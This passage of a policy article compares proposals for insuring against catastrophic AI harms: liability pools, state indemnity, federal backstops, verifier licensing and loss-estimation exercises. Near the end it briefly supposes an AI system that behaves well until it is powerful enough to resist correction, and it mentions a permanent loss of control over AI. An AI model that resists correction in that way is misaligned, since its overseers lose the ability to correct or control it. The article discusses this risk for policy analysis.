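Each developer would owe about 24 times as much as the owner of one reactor. The gap is smaller for companies that own several reactors, since an owner of twenty could owe $3.3 billion. Nuclear owners would spread their payments over almost seven years. On that schedule, each developer would owe about $600 million a year, but the pool would have to borrow to pay victims sooner.

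More seriously, the same shock might ruin all five developers. A utility with other kinds of power station would still have income after a nuclear accident, but a leading AI developer might lose customers, investors and permission to operate within weeks, whether or not its own model was at fault. If three of the five could not pay, the pool would supply $8 billion and the state's share would rise to $91.5 billion.

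Developers could reduce this risk by paying in advance into a fund, which would have to avoid investing in AI companies. If each paid $400 million a year, they would need ten years to save $20 billion, before interest. Until then, the state would be exposed to most of the pool's layer as well as its own.

### Preparing a backstop in stages

CSIS wants Congress to design the federal layer now but put other measures first. A federal standards agency would collect reports of AI incidents. Reporting would be anonymous for minor incidents and mandatory for severe ones in fields such as health care. State and federal officials would map which losses businesses can no longer insure. Congress could sensibly decide what the backstop should cover only after these steps. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson 2025) also takes Price-Anderson as a model.

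The law would have to specify which model failures qualify, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies them. CSIS fears that the parties would otherwise spend the programme's first decade in court. It prefers the nuclear scheme to TRIA because the industry would pay before the government does.

CSIS argues that if private insurance develops well, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But a free guarantee can make companies less careful even if nobody ever claims on it. The guarantee is also valuable, since investors who required 8% a year to keep $79.5 billion ready would charge $6.4 billion annually. If such a disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the state's expected payments would be only $79.5 million a year. A fee of that size would be fairly cheap for five developers, but the state would be carrying a risk for which private investors would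 charge 80 times as much.

CSIS also proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers could see what they were covering. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations from July 2027. Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, funded the CSIS report.

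Ohio's bill would go further and presume that the developer of a verified system is not liable for the kinds of harm the verification covered. A victim would need strong evidence of misconduct or concealment to rebut the presumption. The presumption might encourage developers to submit to checks, but it would stop many claims from reaching the tower.

### Does the nuclear analogy hold?

Almost all these proposals borrow from nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance on the nuclear model. The two industries are most alike at the top of the AI supply chain, where a few large companies build the most advanced models. There are few enough of these companies to inspect and to share an insurance pool, and an accident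 at one would damage the reputation of all.

The similarity weakens once a model is in use. Regulators know where every US reactor is, and an accident at one does not make the others fail. Tens of thousands of organisations use the same few AI models in ways that no single regulator oversees, and one defect could cause losses at many of them at once. Inspecting the developer would catch some defects, but not a hospital's mistake in connecting a sound model to its drug records. A developer abroad might also sell its model worldwide without joining an American pool.

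A trigger for AI cover would cause more disputes than a nuclear one. Nuclear accidents are relatively easy to recognise, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that even Three Mile Island was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disagreement about what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover should apply to incidents of different severity. If criminals used a model to write malware that shut down a power grid, lawyers could argue over whether this was an AI disaster, an ordinary cyberattack or terrorism. The answer could determine which backstop paid, if any.

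The chain of responsibility differs too. One company might train a model, a second adapt it for medical use, a third sell it to clinics, and a criminal misuse it. Trout's exclusive liability would direct all claims to the first company, simplifying insurance and avoiding years of litigation. This is most reasonable when the original model was defective. If the second company had removed the safeguards, the first would still be liable, so the second would have little reason to be careful unless the first could recover the money from it.

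Weil would let victims sue every company whose part in causing the loss was abnormally dangerous. In many states, victims could collect the full amount from any one of these companies, which would then pursue the others for their shares. This would keep all the companies careful, but several insurers would have to hold capital against the same loss. The choice of liability rule matters less for criminals, who are unlikely to be able to pay whatever the rule.

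### Rehearsing disasters on paper

Congress would need some idea of how much a disaster might cost, whichever design it chose. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an annual exercise based on one the US Treasury already runs for terrorism. In the terrorism exercise, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail, and insurers estimate their losses and the government's share.

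In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced an estimate of more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, when more than 700 did. By comparison, 57 firms took part in voluntary exercises at Lloyd's in 2023. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

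An AI version would make insurers search their policies for silent coverage and show how many claims one failure could produce. The results would help Congress decide where each layer of a tower should begin. They would be much less useful for estimating how likely the disaster was, and therefore for setting a fair premium. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger others, and would therefore be far harder to describe than a plane crash at a known location.

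### Losses beyond any payment

A tower like the one above could pay for a disaster costing up to about $20 billion without federal money, provided the developers stayed solvent. The losses from a faulty model that led to thousands of claims against doctors and accountants might fall in this range. A long power grid failure could cost hundreds of billions, and only a state could borrow that much quickly enough. An engineered pandemic could cost even more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion, 100 times the loss in the example. Even a state would probably compensate victims of such a disaster only in part.

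No payment could make up for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, so the proposals can only help prevent such outcomes, which they do in different ways.

| Proposal | How it might help prevent a loss beyond compensation |
|---|---|
| Capped, exclusive liability | Makes developers pay for smaller disasters with similar causes |
| Compulsory cover from a mutual | Funds inspections and shared safety research |
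| Punitive damages | Charge for the risk if a smaller accident reaches court |
| Shared residual liability | Gives developers a reason to watch each other |
| Catastrophe bonds | Cost less for developers with better safety ratings |
| State indemnity | Charges for the risk before training begins |
| Layered tower | Makes safety requirements a condition of state cover |
| Staged federal backstop | Adds incident reports and outside verification |

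Only punitive damages and the state indemnity would include the harm of extinction in what a developer pays. The other proposals assume that preventing smaller disasters would also prevent extinction. That is plausible for better security and monitoring, which would help against both, but less so for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, because it might cause no smaller disasters first. Punitive damages would fail in that case too, since there would be no earlier accident to bring to court.

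The state indemnity could work without a warning accident, but its effect would depend heavily on the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction. At $10 million a life, an estimate of one in a billion would raise the fee for a training run by an affordable $80 million, while one in a million would raise it by $80 billion, which would in effect be a ban.
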